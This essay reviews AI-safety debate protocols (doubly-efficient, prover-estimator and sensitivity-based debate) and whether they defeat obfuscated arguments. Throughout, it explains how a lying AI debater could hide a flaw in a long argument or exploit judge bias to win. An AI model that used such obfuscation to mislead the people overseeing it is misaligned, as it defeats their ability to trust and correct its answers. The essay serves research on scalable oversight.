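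In the prime-counting game, Bob could expose Alice's false total in thirty rounds because he always knew which half of the range contained the error. If she overstates the total by only one and neither player can count large ranges exactly, Bob has to guess which half is wrong each round. His chance of guessing correctly thirty times in a row is 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are true. The honest debater defends the argument, and the liar claims that there is a mistake but that it can't say where. To the judge, this looks almost the same as before, because one debater says that every step holds and the other says that each step has a 1% chance of being false. If the judge examines a step, it is certain to be true in the sound argument and 99% likely to be true in the false one.

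A few more checks hardly help. Suppose the judge starts by thinking that a sound argument and one with a single false step are equally likely. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds them all true. This would happen in 90% of cases even if the argument were false, so the probability that it is sound rises only from 0.5 to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53.

This assumes that the judge never misjudges a step. A judge who is wrong about one step in fifty and checks all 100 would mark about two steps as false in the sound argument and three in the false one. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for their physics questions and found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

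Length and linkage are therefore good reasons for caution, but they do not show that an argument is false, because sound arguments can be long and linked too.

### Obvious replies

A judge who rejected every long linked argument would stop the liar but would also reject many truths. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, each argument had around 30 claims before it was half finished. An expert often reaches an answer quickly, using concepts and instincts built up over years. A judge who lacks them needs a much longer argument in simpler terms, which may look nothing like the expert's reasoning. Longer arguments also give honest debaters more chances to make mistakes. One of the honest arguments about icebergs contained a step that the honest debater would probably have lost, because they had not thought carefully about which supporting quotations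 would be available.

Another possibility is to let the honest debater win by saying "there is an error somewhere". A liar can say the same about a sound argument, and if the judge accepts that claim, no long argument can win. The debaters could instead argue about whether someone would have found an error by now if there were one. That works when the judge can understand the reasons, as with RSA-2048. But an expert's reason may be only that, after many physics problems, one approach feels messy and another clean, as someone noted in a reply beneath Barnes and Christiano's post. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious of an argument about mechanics if it avoided a simpler one about energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

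The liar can follow the recipe without knowing where the flaw is. At each stage it chooses a sub-claim whose truth it is unsure of, so under cross-examination a copy of the liar can answer every question consistently and still have nothing to reveal. If the two debaters are copies of one model, as Barnes and colleagues envisaged, they also know the same things, so the honest debater could name any flaw that the liar knew about.

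The honest debater could also ignore the false argument and present a better one, as Barnes might have done with the perpetual motion machine. Sometimes this would persuade the judge. But the judge would then be weighing two large arguments against each other, which Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid because they doubted it would work in subjects the judge does not understand.

### Writing out the whole argument

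The 2018 theorem assumed an honest debater with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano argued that with realistic limits on computing power, debate can be trusted only for a much smaller class of problems called MA, where a fast checker can verify a written proof of manageable length.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) gave the first formal reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They require the honest debater to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, without doing much more work than solving the problem would take. They also require the number of human judgments to stay fixed however long the argument is. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

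In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of the argument, the other names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. This works because each step is small enough for a person to judge, and the debaters can predict what the person would say. In the 100-step case, the honest critic would check all 100 steps and name the false one. The critic no longer has to guess, because no step needs a further long argument to settle it.

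Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgments on which people often disagree. Suppose a debater is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The debater must state what proportion of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent challenges that figure, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the proportion of raters who agree is close enough to three quarters, and loses otherwise.

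This version requires that tiny changes in those proportions not affect the final answer too much. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition because one mistake barely changes it, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd fails because one mistake reverses the result. A constant K limits how much the probability of the final answer can change relative to the largest change in any single judgment.

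The theorem shows that the number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does not show that a developer could afford them. With the constants in the published protocol, K equal to 1 and natural logarithms, one challenge would take about 20 million samples of human judgment. Constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones.

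The bigger drawback is that a debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. A reader had suggested something similar in a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post, where each debater would write a full argument at the start and the other would quote its weak points. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate might run in practice, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. The original hope was to reach conclusions whose full arguments are far too long to write down. Doubly-efficient debate greatly reduces the human's work, but the AI systems still have to produce and search the complete argument.

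Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful system might reach an answer in reasonable time even when there is no argument of reasonable length that a person could check. They leave open whether another protocol could handle such cases and still give the honest debater an efficient way to win. They later tried to remove the need for the full written argument with prover-estimator debate.

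### Has anyone tested for obfuscation?

There is little evidence that obfuscated arguments work in practice. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could produce them regularly, but they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. The puzzles were also meant to confuse people, so an argument that defeated these debaters might not defeat a specialist who had spent weeks on similar problems. But a system trained to win debates might become much better at hiding errors than people trying it for the first time.

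Buhl and colleagues call this problem the main way in which debate could fail to reach the same verdict as a full examination of the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ways around it as an active area of research.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often trained AI debaters produce obfuscated arguments, or how often their opponents find the flaw. Kenton and colleagues could see when their judge rewarded wrong solutions, because the mathematics problems had known answers. But knowing the right answer is not enough to determine whether a wrong solution won because its error was impossible to find or because the judge ignored a good objection.

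Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closer by training small language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The training did not work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the debater defending the claim often produced sub-claims barely related to it. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and deny that small scale alone explains the failure. Their experiments can't settle whether it does, because the largest model had only 8 billion parameters and the debates were shallow. They say they built no set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their plan for future work puts that test last, after the models have learned to play the game.

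## Does it help to reject arguments that small errors would overturn?

If an honest debater knows that one of 100 steps is false but cannot say which, it has no good way to use that knowledge. Prover-estimator debate lets the debater use this uncertainty to try to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in it in July 2026.

### How a round works

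Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, supplies the probabilities. In earlier protocols, the opponent chose which sub-claim to dispute. Here Alice chooses, but she gains only if she can say whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
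3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. The new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim, which may differ from the one Bob gave before. If it differs in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same measure. If she said "about right", neither side gains.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim. The next round is about that sub-claim, and Bob's probability for it is the new number in dispute.
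6. In the last round, the judge rules on one small claim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with the ruling.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so an honest Alice who exposes a false estimate late in the debate recovers more than she lost earlier. Alice also gets a small starting reward, which increases with the probability Bob gave to her answer. In the last round, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the judge. As in cross-examination, this stops Alice from adapting the evidence to the point in dispute.

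### Why Bob need not find the flaw

Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a drug lowers blood pressure. Both debaters know it doesn't, but neither can explain why. Alice presents a causal chain of 100 steps from the pill to the arteries. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which.

In the shortest version of the game, Alice splits the claim once and the judge then rules on one step. In this example, the stakes are 1/4 for the starting reward, 1/2 for the comparison between Bob's two sets of probabilities, and 1 for the judge's ruling. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero, so Alice gets no starting reward. When he sees the chain, he says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every step then has a 0.99 probability of being true, but the probability that they are all true is zero. This matches his earlier number, so Alice gains nothing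 from the comparison.

She now has to pick a step and say whether Bob's 0.99 is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in the 99 debates out of 100 where the judge finds the step true, and loses 0.99 in the one where she has picked the false step. Her average is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, so her average is still zero. Under rules that let the judge decide the whole debate on one step, the same argument would have won 99 times out of 100.

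Alice could gain only if she knew something about the false step that Bob's numbers do not reflect. If she knew that it was in the first half of the chain, she could pick any step in the second half, say that 0.99 was too low, and gain 0.01 every time. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where a commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He wrote that the guarantee no longer holds if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

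Bob's numbers were easy to find in this example because the steps all looked alike. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, in general, Bob can produce probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test Alice could run would distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains.

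Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth. It shows only that a good Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him by other means. The bound on his size also grows quickly with q, the number of sub-claims in each split, because it contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually treat q as a small constant, so a large argument needs many rounds of small splits.

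### Completeness and soundness

The guarantees come in two parts. Soundness means that a dishonest Alice does not profit from false answers. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can keep her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here d is the number of rounds in which Alice splits a claim and Bob estimates the parts. Bob can shrink the error η by using more computing power, and ρ (rho) limits how fragile an argument may be. If η is small enough to ignore, an Alice who is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn at most about 80% of what she would earn by always being right.

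Completeness means that true answers can win. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power Bob has. An argument is suitable if Alice can answer every sub-claim that could come up and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its sub-claims cannot change the conclusion much.

Soundness requires neither condition. Bob can still beat a fragile argument that Alice presents for a false answer, though he may also beat one she presents for a true answer. A developer who wrongly assumes that most true answers have stable arguments therefore ends up with a less useful system, but the mistake does not cause them to reward false answers.

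### One claim, two arguments

To define stability, let z be the correct answers to the sub-claims and M the rule that derives the conclusion from them. Bob's probabilities p describe possible sets of answers z′. Suppose that, for each sub-claim, the probability that z′ has the wrong answer is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every p that meets this condition,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

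For every claim that might come up in the debate, the error in the conclusion must be no more than ρ times the largest error in any sub-claim. The smallest ρ that works for a set of answers is a quantity mathematicians already knew as fractional block sensitivity.

Now suppose the drug really does lower blood pressure. Alice could argue for this with a 100-step causal chain in which every step is true. She could also cite 100 sound clinical trials and argue that the drug works if more than half of them are sound.

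The chain is very fragile. If Bob underrates each step by 0.01 and says that exactly one step must be false, the probability of the conclusion falls from 1 to 0. The error grows a hundredfold, so ρ is 100. To overturn the argument from trials, Bob has to claim that at least 50 trials are unsound. If he underrates each trial by 0.01, he can assign that claim a probability of at most 0.02. The conclusion then keeps a probability of at least 0.98, so ρ is 2.

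Weaker evidence makes a vote less stable. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug is effective. Bob needs to discredit only a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

This difference affects the payoffs in the short game, where the stakes of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 correspond to ρ = 2. Suppose Alice cites the trials. If Bob honestly gives her claim a probability of 1, she earns only the starting reward of 0.25. If he gives it 0.2, her starting reward falls to 0.05, but he then has two bad options.

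- He can tell the truth about the trials. His new numbers imply a probability of 1 for the claim, which is 0.8 above what he said before, and Alice gains half of that difference, or 0.4.
- He can keep his numbers consistent with 0.2. Because the argument is stable, he must then underrate at least one trial by 0.4 or more. Alice picks that trial, the judge finds it sound, and she gains at least 0.4.

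Either way Alice earns at least 0.45, so Bob would have done better to be honest. But if she presents the true chain instead, he can give the claim a probability of zero and spread his doubt over the steps, as he did when the drug did not work. His probabilities are consistent, and the one he gives each step is only 0.01 from the truth.

| Does the drug work? | Alice's argument | Bob's probability for the claim | Alice's average reward |
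|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 sound trials | 1 | 0.25 |
| Yes | 100 sound trials | 0.2 | at least 0.45 |
| Yes | 100 true steps | 0 | 0.01 |
| No | 99 true steps and one false step | 0 | 0 |

Bob plays the same way in the last two rows, and Alice earns almost the same amount in both. The protocol has stopped rewarding the flawed chain, but it now hardly rewards the sound one.

A developer could admit the sound chain by setting ρ to 100. Any argument that splits into q sub-claims is stable for ρ = q, because the probability that at least one of q answers is wrong can't exceed q times the largest individual error probability. But at ρ = 100, the reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice in the short game would fall from 0.25 to 0.0001. Raising ρ therefore admits more fragile arguments but can make the reward too small to train on.

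The trade-off becomes steeper in longer debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^d if Bob chose sub-claims at random, where q is the number of sub-claims per split and d is the number of rounds. With ten sub-claims per split and five rounds, that means about 32 debates if ρ = 2 and 100,000 with random choice. If ρ is close to q, the protocol has almost no advantage.

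### What the 2026 correction changed

The first version of the protocol used conditional probabilities when it should have used marginal ones. A sub-claim's marginal probability assumes nothing about whether the other sub-claims are true, while a conditional probability assumes that particular ones are true or false. In the 2025 post, Bob could make each estimate depend on whether the earlier sub-claims were true.

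Bob's answer to the 100-step chain shows how much a step's marginal probability can differ from its probability given the earlier steps. His marginal probability for the last step is 0.99. But he also says that exactly one step is false, so if the first 99 are true, his probability for the last one is zero. If the judge examines the last step on its own and rules it true, the ruling is compared with 0.99 and reveals an error of only 0.01, although Bob's conditional probability is as wrong as it could be.

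In the corrected protocol, Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims, or 1,024 combinations for ten sub-claims. The protocol works out the marginal probability of the sub-claim Alice picks and carries it into the next round. Stability therefore has to hold however Bob's errors are related, whether he spreads them out, as he does with the chain, or says that many sub-claims will fail together.

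Barnes had read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps. Under the corrected definition, stability is a matter of degree. Two linked premises have ρ = 2, as do the 100 trials. A proof that Alice repeatedly splits into two halves therefore counts as stable at every level, but ρ equals q, so she gains nothing over random search.

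### Where stable arguments might come from

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest building stable arguments from independent evidence, using John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. Suppose three pieces of evidence support a claim, and Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If they are independent, the probability that at least two hold is about 0.97, so the conclusion is more certain than any single piece. If Bob can instead choose how his doubts are correlated, he can lower that probability to 0.85.

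The 2025 post reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence. The corrected version makes the same claim, but its proofs cover only the protocol itself. It also qualifies the principle that stability matters only for usefulness. If a developer uses voting to obtain stability, the protocol is safe only if the evidence really is independent. Ten studies that all rely on one faulty dataset could form a majority for a false claim, and the protocol doesn't check for this. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent.

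Some true claims may have no stable argument that the debaters can produce. For example, a single bad step can ruin a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that problems divide into claims that need every step to be correct and claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Debaters could then write the precise parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Software seems to need both, because a good set of tests can make it likely, but not certain, that a program works, even if Bob doubts each test.

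Requiring Alice to know the answers to her sub-claims also matters. Irving noted in the forum discussion that one can rewrite a problem mathematically to include any amount of redundant evidence. The rewritten argument would be stable, but useless if no debater could answer its questions.

### Guarantees on average

Both guarantees concern averages, so the result of any one debate can mislead. In the short game, Alice gained 0.01 from her false argument in 99 debates out of 100, and only the rare large loss cancelled those gains. A developer can train on such rewards because training averages over many debates, but a judge who wants to know whether one claim is true learns much less from them.

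The second limit is that the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (Alice) commits to a strategy and a follower (Bob) then picks the best response to it. The proof builds Bob's strategy from Alice's, so if she changes how she argues, a Bob who used to beat her may start to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, to keep him close to his best response. A later protocol is instead meant to have a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does.

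At equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is now a tolerance that the developer chooses. This holds if the share of questions for which Alice lacks a stable argument is at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and the share for which she cannot answer every sub-claim is within the same limit. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each kind of exception occurs in no more than about one question in 400,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a better proof might relax them. As it stands, the theorem offers little reassurance about a subject in which even 1% of true answers have only fragile arguments.

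### Does this solve the problem of obfuscation?

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break large questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, somewhat misleading, and the corrected version still has it. In her view, the difficulty had always been completeness, since a judge can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

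Irving agreed with the comment, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the debate safety case sketch, pushed back. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscation had not realised that it need only threaten completeness, and that the result should significantly change their views.

They are mostly answering different questions. The protocol gives good reason to worry less that a liar could always exploit obfuscation, provided that training can find a good enough Bob. It does little to help debate recognise long, delicate, true arguments, as the table's 0.01 suggests. It still improves on ignoring long arguments, since a long argument can win if it is stable.

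Barnes said the outlook might still be good if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for an arbitrary claim or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. If obfuscated arguments are not rare, a new protocol might distinguish arguments where the debaters would recognise the flawed branch from those where they would not. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when a full proof would be long.

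Only experiments can show how often honest debaters find stable arguments. Pfau proposed a debate about whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, in which the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in that case. Irving thought that most experiments since the original work had been too small or too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted researchers to ask whether debate gives the right answer very reliably rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

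### What a safety case would need

The debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists four requirements for outer alignment, which means giving a system training rewards that match what its developers want. The requirements are a solution to obfuscated arguments, debate itself, good human input, and assurance that the system tries a wide enough range of behaviour during training.

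Soundness alone is not enough for this purpose, because if honest arguments are often unstable, training will fail to reward true answers even if it does not reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could detect this failure, because Alice's average reward would fall below a known threshold. But a high reward is reassuring only if Bob plays close to his best response. If Bob is badly trained, a dishonest Alice could exceed the threshold too. Guan and Hou's unsuccessful training runs suggest that developers can't assume Bob will be competent.

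Prover-estimator debate also needs good human input, which it does not itself supply. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if judges always rated positive-sounding claims as probable. Alice writes the sub-claims and picks one, so she could steer the debate to wherever the judge's bias helps her. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and would lose either way. Irving called systematic bias a big issue, because debate is a shortcut for examining every branch of an argument, and biased judges could reach the wrong answer even if they examined them all.

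Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could assemble all these parts. Irving, by then chief scientist at Resolution, debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and scalable oversight was one of the main subjects. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong contributor gustaf (2026), records Yudkowsky's opening position that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. A protocol with better guarantees would remove one technical obstacle, but Yudkowsky's claim is also about whether institutions are competent enough to use it.

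## How many premises must be checked before an argument can be trusted?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob has a good strategy in prover-estimator debate, but their way of constructing it requires knowing the truth. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives him a strategy he can carry out without knowing which premise is false. He checks one of Alice's premises at random, and the structure of her argument determines how often he should pick each one.

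In one example, Alice is an AI system that has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If most of the 99 do not qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of exposing her. If she had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one could reverse the verdict, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

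### Measuring fragility

The calculation starts from a combining rule, which takes Alice's yes-or-no answers to the sub-claims and returns an answer to the main claim. One rule might return "yes" only if every answer is "yes", and another if more than half are. Any rule must return the right answer to the main claim whenever all of Alice's answers are right.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would change the verdict if all their answers were reversed. Any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves only 49 in favour, but no set of 16 is enough to change the verdict.

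One could measure fragility by counting how many sensitive blocks fit side by side without overlapping. The 66 papers hold three blocks of 17, with 15 papers left over. Fractional block sensitivity also makes use of the leftovers, by letting blocks overlap and giving each block B a weight w(B):

maximise Σ w(B) over all sensitive blocks B, where every w(B) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

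*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that this reduces to the simple count if the weights can only be 0 or 1. If fractions are allowed, we can arrange the 66 papers in a circle and give a weight of 1/17 to every run of 17 consecutive papers. Each paper lies in 17 of the 66 runs, so the weights of the runs containing it add up to exactly 1. The weights of all the runs add up to 66/17, or about 3.9.

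A second program puts weights t(i) on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ t(i) over all sub-claims i, where every t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the weights of the sub-claims in it add up to at least 1.

Giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero meets this condition, because every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66. The total is again 66/17. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks together and the second as hitting every block. The two programs are duals, so their best totals are always equal.

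Bob uses the weights from the second program to choose a sub-claim to check at random. He picks each one with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If Alice's verdict is wrong, the sub-claims she got wrong form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

Computer scientists developed the measure for a similar purpose. Kulkarni and Tal (2016) report in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that it equals, up to a constant factor, a quantity Scott Aaronson had introduced earlier, which is roughly the number of entries a randomised checker must read to verify an untrusted proof.

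### Four arguments

If a conclusion needs all 99 of its sub-claims, each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Each gets a weight of 1 in the second program, so the sensitivity is 99. Bob picks each equally often, and if only one is false, he has a 1 in 99 chance of finding it.

A majority of 50 out of 99 is not much better. Each of the 50 favourable papers is a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is 50. Bob ignores the unfavourable papers, which get no weight.

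Now suppose any one true reason is enough to prove the conclusion, and Alice claims k such reasons. Her verdict is wrong only if all k are false, so there is one sensitive block and the sensitivity is 1, however large k is. Bob can check any one of the reasons, because if the conclusion is false, every reason she claimed is false too.

The table shows how many checks Bob needs for at least a 95% chance of finding a false answer when the verdict is wrong. He picks at random among the sub-claims the verdict depends on and never checks the same one twice.

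| What the conclusion needs | Sub-claims Alice says are true | Sensitivity | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them | k | 1 | 1 |
| More than half of 99 | 66 | 66/17, about 3.9 | 10 |
| More than half of 99 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| All 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 |

If a conclusion needs every one of its linked premises, the argument's sensitivity equals the number of premises. If convergent reasons each prove the conclusion on their own, the sensitivity is 1. If they each give only some support, the sensitivity falls in between and depends on how far the evidence exceeds what the conclusion needs.

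The measure also applies to arguments that mix the two kinds of support, such as the three crash reports that all assumed production used a certain version of a library. The claim that there is a bug needs the library assumption and at least one genuine crash. The assumption is therefore one sensitive block, and the three crashes together are another. These blocks do not overlap, so the sensitivity is 2, and Bob should spend half his checks on the library version. If he divided his checks equally among the four sub-claims, only a quarter would go to the library version.

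An argument's sensitivity can depend on the verdict, even under the same rule. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether any of 99 inputs crashes a program. The reviewing debater, who says at least one does, needs to be right about only one input, so the sensitivity is 1. The coding debater, who says none does, needs to be right about all of them, so the sensitivity is 99. A judge should expect to work much harder to confirm the second claim.

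### The protocol

Before the debate, the two sides agree on the combining rule, the number of rounds d and a sensitivity limit ρ.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one yes or no. If the combining rule does not turn these answers into the answer she has just given, she loses.
3. Bob works out the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above ρ, she loses.
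4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with the probabilities from the second program. The next round is about Alice's answer to that sub-claim.
5. After d rounds, the judge rules on the last sub-claim that Bob picked. Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling.

A dishonest Bob might object to an argument that is within the limit. To prevent this, the judge can require him to list sensitive blocks with weights that satisfy the first program and add up to more than ρ. He never needs to list more blocks than there are sub-claims, and a short script can check the list.

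The proof that Bob catches lies follows one false answer down the tree of sub-claims. Suppose Alice's answer to the main claim is false. At least one of her answers to the sub-claims must also be false, because the rule would have turned correct answers into the correct verdict. Reversing exactly her false answers would make them all correct and change the verdict, so they form a sensitive block. Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the probability that she has already lost or is still defending a false answer is at least

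1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = 1/ρ^d.

If she is still defending one, the judge rules against her.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a single debate catches a lie at least 1 time in 64. That is too low to rely on, but Bob can repeat the debate with fresh random choices. The probability that a lie survives 191 independent runs is at most (63/64)^191, just under 5%. Each run uses one human judgment, so the judge makes 191 rulings. If Alice splits every claim into 99 sub-claims, the full tree ends in 99^3 = 970,299 claims. With five rounds, Bob would need 3,067 runs to get below 5%, and the full tree would end in about 9.5 billion claims.

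Repeatedly halving a fragile argument doesn't reduce the work of checking it. If all 128 steps are necessary, seven halvings with a sensitivity of 2 each still give a total sensitivity of 2^7, or 128.

### Could any protocol need fewer checks?

Far fewer checks would be needed if an opponent could find the false step. In the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge must read if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one that is wrong. For a computation of about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means and 3 more to check it.

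Without that ability, Bob can't do much better than random sampling. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound by treating Bob and the judge as a single checker who consults at most m human judgments. Suppose Alice's answers are all correct and every split has sensitivity at least ρ. Sensitivities multiply down the tree, so the whole argument has sensitivity at least ρ^d. The first program then implies that, however the checker chooses questions, at least one sensitive block of final claims has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of being examined.

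In a hypothetical second world, the judge would give the opposite answer on every claim in that block. The main claim is false there, but a checker that never looks inside the block sees no difference between the two worlds. To be right at least 95% of the time in each, a checker must consult at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgments. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 58. The protocol uses 191, so no other protocol could reduce the number by much more than a factor of three.

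This argument requires the final claims to all be different, since otherwise one ruling could settle many of them. The bound also counts judgments that Bob predicts for himself, so it does not conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge rules only once but the debaters must search the whole tree.

A more important assumption is that human judgment is a black box. The debaters can ask questions and see the answers but cannot inspect how the judge reaches them. If the judge is instead a computer program that they can inspect, a classical theorem shows that a single untrusted system can convince a fast checker of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. Doing the same with a person would require something like the source code of human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether partly relaxing the assumption would help, or whether Bob could make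 better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Is the second debater necessary?

Bob needs so little knowledge in this protocol that he may not need to be an AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to do without him in *How to Avoid Debate*. They point out that debate works only if both models have an incentive to debate, their abilities are equal, and one of them tells the truth.

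One of their examples is a long legal contract written by a language model, in which a person would have to approve every passage. A checker could instead test a random sample, provided that the verdict would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers changed. The number of human answers needed then grows roughly as 1/ε. In some versions, the model first sends a short checksum calculated from all its answers, which limits how far it can change them after it receives the checker's questions. If the verdict depends on every answer, the checker has to test them all, so removing Bob does not reduce the number of human answers needed to check a fragile argument.

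Li and colleagues show that an argument that tolerates a fraction ε of errors has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Their measure can benefit from uneven structure, because Bob may check some sub-claims more often than others. With 66 favourable papers out of 99, a checker who samples all 99 equally finds a false answer at least 17% of the time, whereas Bob ignores the 33 that Alice has already conceded and succeeds at least 26% of the time. Chen and colleagues' method also requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split each claim when the debate reaches it, so the two approaches suit different tasks.

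### What improves on prover-estimator debate

Both protocols handle the same arguments, because the stability condition in prover-estimator debate is a limit on fractional block sensitivity. In that debate, Bob tries to cast as much doubt as possible on a true conclusion without changing any sub-claim's probability by more than ε. He spreads probability over sensitive blocks, just as the first program spreads weight. The most doubt he can create is ε times this sensitivity.

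The new protocol gives stronger guarantees for these arguments than prover-estimator debate, where soundness held on average over many questions. Its 1/ρ^d bound applies to each question separately. Honest play is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob's best strategy no longer depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they report no training runs.

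All four of them also worked on the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper, which expressed the belief that an average-case analysis was necessary. The new protocol avoids that analysis by requiring more of Alice, who must answer every sub-claim before Bob chooses one. Bob can then work out how sensitive her argument is and reject it if it is too fragile. In prover-estimator debate, he had to find probabilities that held up even against fragile arguments, and the bound on his size contained the factor 2^(3q) for q sub-claims.

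With 99 sub-claims, that factor would be too large to be practical, but Bob can use symmetry to find the weights for a majority vote. An arbitrary rule could be much harder because 99 sub-claims have 2^99 possible blocks. The rule therefore needs a simple structure for Bob to do his job with little computation.

The most useful change for a judge is that repeating the debate now helps with a single question. If the assumptions hold, running the debate 191 times gives an answer about one particular research paper.

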